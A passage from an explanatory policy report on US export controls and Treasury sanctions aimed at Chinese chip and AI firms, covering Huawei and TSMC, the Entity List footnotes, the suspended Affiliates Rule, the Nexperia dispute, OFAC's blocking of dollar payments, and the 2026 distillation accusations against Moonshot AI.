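4. TSMC needs a licence to send them from Taiwan to China. BIS presumes denial unless the items fall under the exception for 4G and older equipment.
5. If TSMC ships without a licence, it risks losing its export privileges, and with them the American machines, spare parts and software it needs to serve its other customers.

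TSMC could not easily replace the machines. In 2023, CSIS found that every 7-nanometre chip factory in the world still relied on controlled American technology.

Chipmakers had until September 14, 2020 to deliver chips already in production for Huawei. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the May rule and said in July that it did not plan to ship to the company after the deadline. Huawei was widely thought to be TSMC's second-largest customer. Huawei had several months before the deadline to build up its stock of chips.

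### What Huawei lost

Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. Its phone business suffered most because it needed advanced chips in far greater numbers than the network business did. CSIS reports that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 but told investors in early 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

These figures partly reflect Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business in November 2020, after which Honor's revenue and phones no longer counted towards Huawei's totals. Huawei sold Honor because of the chip controls, and the sale let it save its remaining chips for network equipment and more expensive phones. It is therefore fair to attribute most of the fall to the rule, though Honor kept some of the lost sales under its new owners.

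Huawei could still get licensed chips for 4G phones, but it was essentially shut out of the 5G phone market for about three years. It returned in August 2023 with the Mate60 Pro. HiSilicon designed the phone's 7-nanometre processor, and SMIC made it. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers then said Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, a quarter of its 2019 sales.

### Footnotes for other firms

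BIS has since used the same method against other companies. These special versions of the foreign direct product rule apply to a company on the Entity List only if BIS adds a numbered footnote to its entry.

| Footnote | Firms | Foreign-made goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Any item that meets the product test |
| 3 (2022) | Russian and Belarusian military users and firms that buy for them | Any item that meets a broader product test |
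| 4 (2022) | Firms involved in supercomputing and advanced chips | Any item that meets a slightly broader product test than Huawei's |
| 5 (2024) | Firms involved in advanced chip production | Chipmaking equipment and its components |

Footnote 2 is an exception for cybersecurity work with Huawei. BIS kept this exception when the temporary general licence ended. Other versions of the rule apply to countries or types of product and do not depend on a footnote. One of them brings Nvidia's Taiwanese-made AI chips under the EAR, whoever the buyer is.

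On September 12, 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and several related firms for trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernization. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) imposed a licence requirement on the whole group for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS added footnote 4 only to the listings of Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC Technology, because both were involved in producing high-performance chips, including AI chips. BIS also said that Shanghai Fudan had supplied technology to Russian military users.

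A Korean company that uses American machines to make an ordinary memory chip with no American parts would need a US licence to sell it to Shanghai Fudan, because the sale would meet both tests under footnote 4. It would not need a licence to sell the same chip to Shenzhen Fudan Microelectronics, which BIS listed on the same day without a footnote, because the chip would be outside the EAR. The exception is a sale in which the company knows, or should know, that the chip is going into one of Shanghai Fudan's products. Kharon describes Sino IC as a minority-owned subsidiary of Shanghai Fudan, so BIS had to name it separately. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule, which requires 50 percent ownership, would not have covered it through Shanghai Fudan's stake alone.

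### Chipmaking equipment and the single chip

BIS introduced Footnote 5 in December 2024, when it was trying to stop Chinese foundries from buying foreign equipment instead of American equipment. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the new rules, counted sixteen firms with the footnote, including subsidiaries of SMIC, several factories working with Huawei, and XMC, a memory maker owned by YMTC.

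The product test for these firms is broader than Huawei's. A foreign machine also meets it if the machine contains a chip from a factory with essential equipment based on US technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that sellers should presume every chip comes from such a factory. Almost all modern chipmaking machines contain chips, so in practice the test covers almost all of them.

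BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for this equipment if it contains a US-origin chip. A $50 American chip in the control unit of a $10 million machine makes up 0.0005 percent of the machine's value, far below the 25 percent threshold, but the machine is still subject to the EAR if the buyer's Entity List entry carries footnote 5. Rhodium calls this the "single chip de minimis" standard.

In the same rule, BIS created a version for the most advanced chipmaking equipment going to anyone in China, listed or not. By April 2026, BIS had also extended the footnote 5 version to equipment for any factory in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips. This would cover an unlisted memory maker such as CXMT if one of its factories made such chips.

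### Exemptions for allies

Sellers in many allied countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, do not need a US licence for this equipment. BIS explained that their governments belong to international export control regimes and have the legal power to control the key machines themselves. For the most advanced machines, a seller can also qualify for the exemption if its government has adopted controls equivalent to US ones.

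The exemption under footnote 5 depends on where a machine ships from and where the seller is headquartered. A Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands needs no US licence. If it ships from a plant in Malaysia, it needs one only for a group of tools that can serve both older and more advanced production. An American company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence for the whole range. The requirement for subsidiaries matters because American companies make much of their equipment in Singapore and Malaysia, and some of it was previously outside US rules.

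Rhodium saw the exemptions as a way to press allies to adopt their own controls, since a government that did so could decide on its companies' licences itself instead of leaving the decision to Washington. BIS had already tried this in October 2023, when it removed the de minimis threshold for certain lithography machines unless the exporting country controlled them. Japan had put the machines on its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. In December 2024, South Korea and Singapore had not yet adopted equivalent controls, so their companies needed US licences for the equipment covered. Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel were not on the exempt lists either.

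These exemptions apply only to chipmaking equipment. A Japanese or German company that wants to sell Huawei a chip made on American machines is in the same position as TSMC.

### Overreach or jurisdiction over technology

Under international law, a state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that made chips in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Critics therefore see the rule as an attempt to make American law binding in other countries.

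This dispute is older than the Huawei case. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gives a state no authority over the foreigners who hold them. A Dutch court ordered a US-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods despite the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions later that year.

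The US government replies that it can regulate where a foreign company's product goes if the company could not have made it without American technology. BIS argued in 2024 that its new rules "simply recognize" that machines already restricted when they come from the United States should also be restricted when foreign companies make them with US technology. It cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority, but that is an American law and cannot settle what international law allows.

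The US has a much stronger argument for controlling TSMC's processors than for controlling a machine that contains a single chip. TSMC chose to build its factories around American equipment and still depends on the manufacturers for parts and service. A toolmaker may have bought an ordinary control chip from a distributor without knowing which machines had made it. The link to US technology then runs from an American design to a machine, to a chip made on that machine, and finally to the toolmaker's product. A rule that consistently followed such links would exclude few modern industrial products.

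Rhodium suggests that the rules also have a commercial purpose: to prevent foreign suppliers from taking the business that American companies have had to give up. BIS's 2020 complaint about unequal treatment is consistent with this. A commercial purpose would not rule out the security case, since a control achieves little if a competitor can supply the same machine the next day, but it helps explain why allied governments are suspicious. China has begun to write its own extraterritorial export rules, modelled on the American ones.

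### Where Washington needs help

The United States has to ask other governments to restrict some products. The Trump administration had to persuade the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, and the two governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in early 2020. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship the machines to China. The agreement made it harder for SMIC to advance beyond 7 nanometres, but SMIC reached 7 nanometres with an older type of lithography machine, which the Dutch restricted only later.

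Allied help matters just as much after a machine is installed, because chipmaking tools need regular servicing and replacement parts. Rhodium describes cutting these off as a priority in US negotiations with allies. Washington hoped that without foreign engineers, too many of China's advanced chips would be defective. Germany, whose companies supply important parts of the equipment, had so far resisted following the American controls.

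BIS also has limited means of checking what happens abroad. Its officials can inspect goods in other countries, but its regulations require them to follow local law as far as possible. They depend heavily on what suppliers know and report. Suppliers can be deceived, as TSMC was by customers acting for Huawei. The memory chips in Huawei's Mate60 Pro came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the US restrictions and was investigating how Huawei got the chips.

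Companies obey the rule because they have something to lose, but Chinese firms already on the Entity List have much less to lose. The August 2020 rule also covers transfers within China. As worded, it requires SMIC, which uses American machines, to get a licence before supplying Huawei with a processor, just as TSMC would have to. CSIS considered it clear that SMIC had used American technology to make the Mate60 Pro's chip, but less clear whether anyone had broken US law. TSMC gave up one large customer to protect its access to American equipment, whereas SMIC had already lost much of that access and had a reason to keep supplying Huawei because of its orders.

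## How ownership rules treat subsidiaries of listed firms

An Entity List entry applies to one legal person. Under BIS's traditional practice, it also covers the firm's branches in the same country, but not its subsidiaries. BIS has to list those individually because they are separate companies. A listed chip designer in Shanghai can therefore set up a wholly owned subsidiary, and suppliers can send that subsidiary ordinary components that they would need a licence to send to the designer.

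The subsidiary may not simply hand the components to its listed parent. A supplier needs a licence if it knows they are meant for the parent, but suppliers often don't know. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, told Kharon that it was "easy" for a listed company to set up a new subsidiary outside the list. BIS usually responded by adding subsidiaries to the list by name, as it did with Huawei's.

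Some subsidiaries are a concern in their own right. BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, an engineering software maker, and one of its direct subsidiaries because they developed software for Chinese military customers. Kharon then found that several unlisted companies lower in the group had also done business for years with military users, including the People's Liberation Army.

### OFAC's 50 percent rule

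The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has long treated a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company appears on no list. CTILS's *U.S. Sanctions Evasion Crackdown* (2026), a compliance guide for Chinese companies, explains how this works with indirect ownership. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked. OFAC checks each link in the chain separately instead of multiplying the percentages, so B is blocked because A is a blocked company that owns half of it, even though the original blocked person's economic share of B is only a quarter.

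OFAC also looks beyond formal ownership. In March 2026 it published guidance on sham transactions, in which a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing a Russian oligarch's investments through his nephew.

The 50 percent rule has mattered little for Chinese chipmakers so far, because the best-known ones are on the Entity List and not the SDN List.

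### What the Affiliates Rule changed

On September 29, 2025, BIS adopted OFAC's ownership threshold for its own lists. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. It did the same for the Military End-User List and for some parties on the SDN List. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) pointed out that the rule did not cover companies whose owners are only on the Pentagon's 1260H List or the NS-CMIC List.

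Four features of the rule determine how it works in practice:

- **Aggregation.** BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, even if they have nothing to do with each other.
- **Indirect ownership.** A company that falls under the rule counts as a restricted owner when BIS looks at the companies below it.
- **The strictest restriction.** If the listed owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest licence requirement and review policy apply to the company they own.
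- **Unclear ownership.** A supplier that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If it can't, it must apply for a licence or find an exception that covers the sale.

The foreign direct product rule works the same way. If Huawei owns 10 percent of a company and another listed firm owns 40 percent, their combined 50 percent stake makes the company restricted. Because Huawei is one of the owners, the Huawei-specific version of the foreign direct product rule also applies to the company.

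Under the rule, the End-User Review Committee could exempt an individual subsidiary if the committee saw no significant risk that goods would reach the listed parent. The subsidiary could request an exemption itself. BIS also issued a temporary licence, valid until November 28, 2025, for dealings with affected companies in allied countries and with certain joint ventures.

### A worked example

Suppose two listed Chinese firms, Alpha and Beta, own 30 percent and 25 percent of a third company, Gamma, and unlisted investors own the rest. Suppliers need a licence to send Alpha anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. They need a licence to send Beta an item only if it is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of specifically controlled goods and technologies, and BIS reviews those applications case by case.

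Two listed firms, Alpha and Beta, own 30 percent and 25 percent of Gamma. Their stakes add up to 55 percent, so the Affiliates Rule covers Gamma. Alpha's restrictions are stricter than Beta's, so they apply to Gamma in full, and they would still apply if the two stakes were swapped.

Gamma owns 50 percent of Delta. The rule covers Delta because Gamma counts as a restricted owner and holds half of it, even though Alpha and Beta's combined economic interest in Delta is 27.5 percent (55 percent × 0.5). Delta's 40 percent stake in Epsilon is below the threshold.

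| Company | Restricted owners | Old practice | Affiliates Rule | OFAC's rule, if Alpha and Beta were on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Alpha 30%, Beta 25% | Not restricted unless BIS lists it | Restricted on Alpha's terms | Blocked |
| Delta | Gamma 50% | Not restricted unless BIS lists it | Restricted on Alpha's terms | Blocked |
| Epsilon | Delta 40% | Not restricted unless BIS lists it | Not restricted, but suppliers must make further checks | Not automatically blocked |

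If Alpha then bought 10 percent of Epsilon directly, the total would reach 50 percent, and both the Affiliates Rule and OFAC's rule would cover Epsilon.

### How many companies the rule would add

In October 2025 the data company WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese companies that the rule covered, about 15 for each of the roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List itself. Before BIS adopted the rule, Kharon estimated that it would add "thousands of subsidiaries" in nearly 100 countries and territories. Kharon later found that most were tied to listed parties in Russia and China.

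Both companies sell ownership screening, so they benefit from high estimates. Neither estimate shows how many of these subsidiaries buy anything subject to the EAR.

BIS expected far less paperwork than such figures suggest. Its estimates add up to about 250 extra licence applications in the first year, across all the lists the rule covered. That total is plausible only if most of the newly restricted companies buy few controlled goods, or if their suppliers would stop selling to them rather than apply for licences that BIS would probably refuse.

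### Nexperia

The best-known test of the Affiliates Rule involved Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia itself was not listed, but the rule covered it from the day it took effect.

The next day, September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which let him block company decisions that might harm production in Europe. No one had invoked the act since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). On October 1 several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote, and placed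 all but one of the shares under an administrator.

China responded on October 4 by requiring export permits for products from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia was vulnerable because it makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. In a letter to parliament that November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs blamed uncertainty and long waits over the permits for shortages that halted production at some customers. Honda cut output at a plant in Canada, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

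There is good evidence that American pressure contributed to the dispute. On June 12, 2025, US officials told their Dutch counterparts that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced", according to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). CNN reported that replacing the CEO was to be a condition for exempting Nexperia from the Entity List restrictions, and that the Dutch economy ministry had already warned the company that a 50 percent rule might be coming. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang had resisted changes that might have protected Nexperia from the new restrictions.

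In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister told parliament that he had issued the order without instructions from, or consultation with, any other country. He said he issued it because Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. His account is compatible with the June minutes, since the Dutch government could have known what Washington wanted and still decided on the order itself.

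The court also had grounds that did not depend on US policy. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Nexperia had placed very large wafer orders with a struggling Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal linked his conduct to US policy when it returned to the case in 2026. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, it found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", broken agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers.

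The Affiliates Rule therefore probably explains much of the timing and made an existing conflict worse, but the court acted because of Zhang's conduct. The car-chip shortage followed from China's export restrictions and, later, a split between Nexperia's Chinese and European operations. The rule did not directly cause the shortage, because BIS's temporary licence still allowed suppliers to deal with Nexperia's European sites.

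Chinese permits began to arrive after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, 2025. The court's measures stayed in place, so headlines about the Netherlands handing back control were misleading. The dispute has since spread to Chinese courts, one of which froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of Nexperia-linked assets, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

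The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). If Wingtech's share fell below half and the other owners were unlisted, Nexperia would also fall outside any reinstated Affiliates Rule.

### The suspension

The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare earths. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and China extended some of its own suspended measures by two months. BIS had announced no further change by early December 2026.

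For now the old practice applies again, so Gamma and Delta could buy ordinary components without a licence. OFAC's 50 percent rule remains in force. BIS says it will consider the public comments on the Affiliates Rule in future rulemaking, so the rule could return in a different form.

### Is the rule worth its cost?

Supporters of the rule have a strong case against the old practice of naming subsidiaries individually. A listed firm can register a new company in days, but BIS needs evidence, a committee vote and a published rule to restrict it. An ownership threshold covers the new company as soon as it exists. It also spares officials much of the work of finding and naming subsidiaries. BIS gave this as one of its reasons for the change.

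The Affiliates Rule gave suppliers a new duty to investigate their customers' ownership, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* called "eye-popping". Suppliers could previously check a customer's name against a government database. Under the rule, a customer missing from the database might still be restricted, and a supplier that investigated carefully but reached the wrong answer could still be liable.

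BIS answered that companies should already be doing this ownership research to comply with OFAC's rule. That answer is only partly convincing because, although the method is the same, the Entity List contains many more Chinese technology firms whose holdings suppliers would have to trace. BIS also acknowledged that ownership information can be hard to find when a listed firm is privately held.

### Cutting a stake to 49 percent

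A threshold also lets listed firms calculate exactly how much of a subsidiary they must sell to free it from restrictions. If Alpha sold 6 percent of Gamma to an unlisted investor, the listed firms' combined stake would fall from 55 to 49 percent. Gamma would no longer be restricted, and neither would Delta, whose only restricted owner was Gamma.

Similarly, under OFAC's rule, a company is no longer automatically blocked if its blocked owner genuinely reduces its stake to below half through a sale outside US jurisdiction that involves no US persons. A sale to a buyer who secretly holds the shares for the old owner would not count as genuine.

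Alpha might keep considerable influence over Gamma through board seats or supply contracts. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks, but neither triggers a licence requirement by itself. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. A lower threshold would force listed firms to give up more of a company to free it from the restrictions, but suppliers would have to trace many more small shareholdings. BIS can still list a minority-owned company by name, as it did with Shanghai Fudan's affiliate Sino IC, but it has to find such companies one at a time, as it did before the rule.

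## How Treasury listings cut a firm off from dollars

Although Huawei is on the Entity List, US law still lets it pay a foreign supplier in dollars for goods not subject to the EAR. An SDN listing would end those payments, because banks settle nearly all cross-border dollar payments between companies through accounts in the United States.

### One payment from Shenzhen to Seoul

Suppose a Chinese chip company owes a Korean supplier $5 million for chemicals made in Korea. The chip company banks with Bank A in Shenzhen and the supplier with Bank B in Seoul. To make dollar payments, a foreign bank needs an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account. Bank A has one at Bank X and Bank B has one at Bank Y, both in New York.

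1. The chip company tells Bank A to pay, and Bank A takes $5 million from the company's dollar deposit.
2. Bank A sends Bank X an instruction naming the payer and the payee, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. The message itself moves no money.
3. Bank X takes $5 million from Bank A's correspondent account and pays Bank Y through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a clearing house that large banks own.
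4. Bank Y adds $5 million to Bank B's correspondent account.
5. Bank B credits the supplier in Seoul.

Neither company has any presence in the United States, but the money moves between American banks in steps 3 and 4. Bank A would gain nothing by using a New York branch of its own, because OFAC treats US branches of foreign banks as US persons.

Now suppose OFAC puts the chip company on the SDN List. Bank X's screening software finds the name at step 3. Bank X may not complete the payment or send the money back. It must move the $5 million into a blocked account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The supplier goes unpaid, the chip company loses the use of its money, and normally neither can get the money released without an OFAC licence.

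In practice, the payment would probably fail at step 1. Bank A can also check the SDN List, and it would rather turn away one customer than risk losing the correspondent account that all its other customers depend on.

### What still works in yuan

The chip company could pay in yuan instead. Bank A would send the money through CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, to a yuan account that Bank B holds at a Chinese bank. No American bank would take part, so the payment would not break US blocking rules as long as no US person was involved in some other way.

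A Korean supplier still takes a risk by accepting yuan. OFAC can usually block a foreign company for giving a blocked firm "material" support, whatever the currency, and under some programmes it can also penalise the supplier's bank. Any export rules that cover the chemicals under the EAR still apply. Yuan are also less useful to the supplier than dollars, because China restricts the movement of money across its border.

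Payments inside China would continue mostly unchanged. A blocked firm could still pay its staff, buy Chinese equipment and sell to Chinese customers, so blocking hurts an exporter far more than a firm that buys and sells mostly at home.

### What blocking does beyond payments

US persons must freeze any property of the blocked firm that they hold, including shares, goods in a warehouse and money they owe it. For Huawei this would include patent royalties from American companies.

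American insurers could no longer cover the firm's factories or cargo. Foreign insurers often pass part of their risk to American reinsurers, and many policies suspend cover when paying a claim would expose the insurer to sanctions.

American companies would also have to stop supplying software updates, cloud computing and technical support. The EAR already restrict many exports of software to listed firms, but blocking covers services too, even when nothing crosses a border.

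Many non-US companies go further than the law requires because they can't easily tell which dealings are safe, and one customer is rarely worth risking an investigation by OFAC. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. He also described European banks closing accounts, although US law did not require them to.

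The best precedent for listing a large industrial company is Rusal, the aluminium producer that OFAC blocked in April 2018 under the Russia sanctions. Its Hong Kong shares lost about half their value on the next trading day. Buyers in Europe and elsewhere stopped taking its metal, and the world price of aluminium rose by roughly 30 percent within two weeks. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal. It lifted the block in January 2019, after the oligarch Oleg Deripaska gave up majority ownership of Rusal's parent company.

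### When a foreign firm breaks US law

Since 2007, IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, has also prohibited anyone from causing a violation. A foreign company can therefore be liable even if it sells no American goods and employs no Americans.

Suppose the blocked chip company pays its Korean supplier through an unlisted shell company, and the supplier agrees to put the shell's name on the invoice. Bank X sees nothing suspicious and processes the payment. The bank has violated the sanctions by providing a service to a blocked firm, and both the chip company and the supplier have caused that violation. If they had used yuan without involving American banks, they would not have caused it.

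OFAC applied this rule to SCG Plastics, a Thai trading company, in 2024. SCG had sold plastic resin from an Iranian joint venture, asked its buyers to pay in dollars, and left the Iranian origin off the paperwork. US banks processed 467 payments worth $291 million. SCG agreed to pay $20 million, about 7 percent of that total.

SCG faced a maximum civil penalty of about $582 million, far more than its actual penalty. The maximum for each violation is the greater of a fixed sum, about $378,000 in 2025, and twice the value of the transaction. As under the export rules, liability is strict, and wilful violations can lead to prison. The government has had ten years to bring a case since Congress doubled the time limit in 2024.

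### The securities ban

The best-known Chinese chip and AI firms carry much weaker listings, which leave their dollar payments alone.

| Dealing | SDN List | NS-CMIC List | 1260H List |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US bank processes the firm's dollar payment | Forbidden; the bank freezes the money | Allowed | Allowed |
| A US company sells it cloud services | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A US fund buys its publicly traded shares | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
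| The Pentagon buys its products | Forbidden | Not affected by this listing | Forbidden |

The NS-CMIC ban began with an order that President Trump issued in November 2020 and President Biden rewrote in June 2021. The ban covers a company's publicly traded shares and bonds, as well as funds and derivatives that give exposure to them.

When OFAC listed Huawei's parent, it gave investors until June 3, 2022 to sell their holdings. But Huawei belongs to its employees through a shareholding scheme and has no publicly traded shares. The six securities identified in its entry appear to be Chinese domestic bonds, so the investment ban gives Washington very little leverage over it. SMIC, which is also on the list, lost potential American buyers for its shares, which trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai.

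The AI company SenseTime provides a fairly clear test of how a listing affects funding. The Treasury listed it on December 10, 2021, during its Hong Kong share offering. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and relaunched within two weeks. It still raised about $740 million, close to its original target, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

In February 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter in which seven lawmakers, including Senator Tom Cotton and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury to consider extending the ban on securities trading to more firms. They named the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chip designers Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, and Tencent and Zhipu. CXMT was then planning to raise $4 billion in Shanghai. The lawmakers did not ask the Treasury to block any of these firms.

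Such a ban may not hurt these firms much. Moore Threads had been on the Entity List for two years when it raised about $1.1 billion in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose more than fivefold on their first day. An Entity List entry does not stop Americans from buying shares, but the sale shows that Chinese investors will readily fund a chip firm the US government has singled out.

A separate Treasury programme on outbound investment restricts private American stakes in certain Chinese technology companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that the Treasury moved to expand the programme that October.

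### The Pentagon's list

The June 2026 update brought the 1260H List to a total of 188 entities, including subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster counted just over twenty newly designated parent companies and ten removals.

To be listed, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also have sufficient ties to the Chinese military or contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. An affiliation with China's industry ministry can be enough, which helps explain why the list includes makers of consumer goods.

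The Pentagon's purchasing ban so far covers only direct purchases. From June 30, 2027, it will also cover listed companies' products supplied by contractors, except components. A related rule bars the Pentagon from contracting with any company that employs a lobbyist who also works for a listed firm, so American lobbyists must choose between clients.

The listing also affects exports indirectly. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS treated an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag", meaning exporters should check whether a listed customer was a military end user.

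Share prices have reacted sharply but briefly. Tencent fell about 7 percent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, but by mid-February it was trading above its earlier price. Xiaomi fell about 10 percent in a day when the Pentagon put it on a predecessor list in January 2021. That listing would have triggered a securities ban, but a court suspended it and the Pentagon withdrew it within months. These falls mostly reflect investors' fears about what will come next. In June 2026, when Alibaba and Baidu rejected the Pentagon's label, Liu (2026) reported similar worries in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*.

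### Has OFAC blocked a Chinese firm for buying chips?

As of early December 2026, OFAC has not publicly blocked a Chinese firm for acquiring advanced chips for China's own use. It has blocked many Chinese electronics suppliers for serving Russia or Iran, and it has blocked Chinese technology companies over hacking. Washington has used export controls to address concerns about China's own computing power.

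The closest case is the October 2026 US sanctions on five Chinese firms over Google's AI trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and promised to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure in China. A jury convicted him in January of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. A judge later threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

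OFAC froze the property of MiraclePlus's venture funds and also barred the funds from bank transfers and foreign exchange under US jurisdiction, with an exception for importing goods. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The State Department treated that investment as significant support for the theft of Google trade secrets, but did not find that MiraclePlus itself had stolen anything, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its funds, but they got no wind-down period for Zhisuan.

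Venture investors in China have reason to worry about this case, since backing the wrong founder was enough to draw sanctions. It matters little to chip buyers because its legal basis, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), requires a significant theft of trade secrets, and smuggling Nvidia processors is not trade-secret theft.

### The threat over distillation

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. American officials accused Moonshot of building it through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He also wrote on X that week that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be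 on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) noted that such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model developers.

According to MeriTalk, Bessent's evidence was that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Such a watermark could show that a developer had trained on an American model's output, but not how the developer got it. Text from American chatbots is all over the internet, and a developer can train on some of it without intending to copy a rival.

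China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and argued that developers in both countries widely use distillation, according to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

The legal basis for sanctions is uncertain too. Bessent spoke of theft, which suggests sanctions under PAIPA. The State Department first used that law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). But a model's answers are not obviously trade secrets when the developer sells them to any customer. The White House had concluded in a memorandum that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets were inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026).

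Congress has considered filling the gap with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies that extract American models' capabilities. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without opposition. Critics objected that it relied on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can change at will. They wanted it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supported both the bill and Entity List action, arguing that they would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

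By early December neither the Treasury nor Commerce had publicly listed a Chinese developer for distillation. Several other things had happened:

- **July:** BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips. Talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were preliminary, according to Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.
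- **October:** Anthropic introduced defences that it said cut the amount of model reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such measures made government action less urgent, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, recounts.
- **October:** The US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry condemned the order in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).
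- **November:** The Megaspeed listings also took in a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), but they concerned chip diversion, not distillation.

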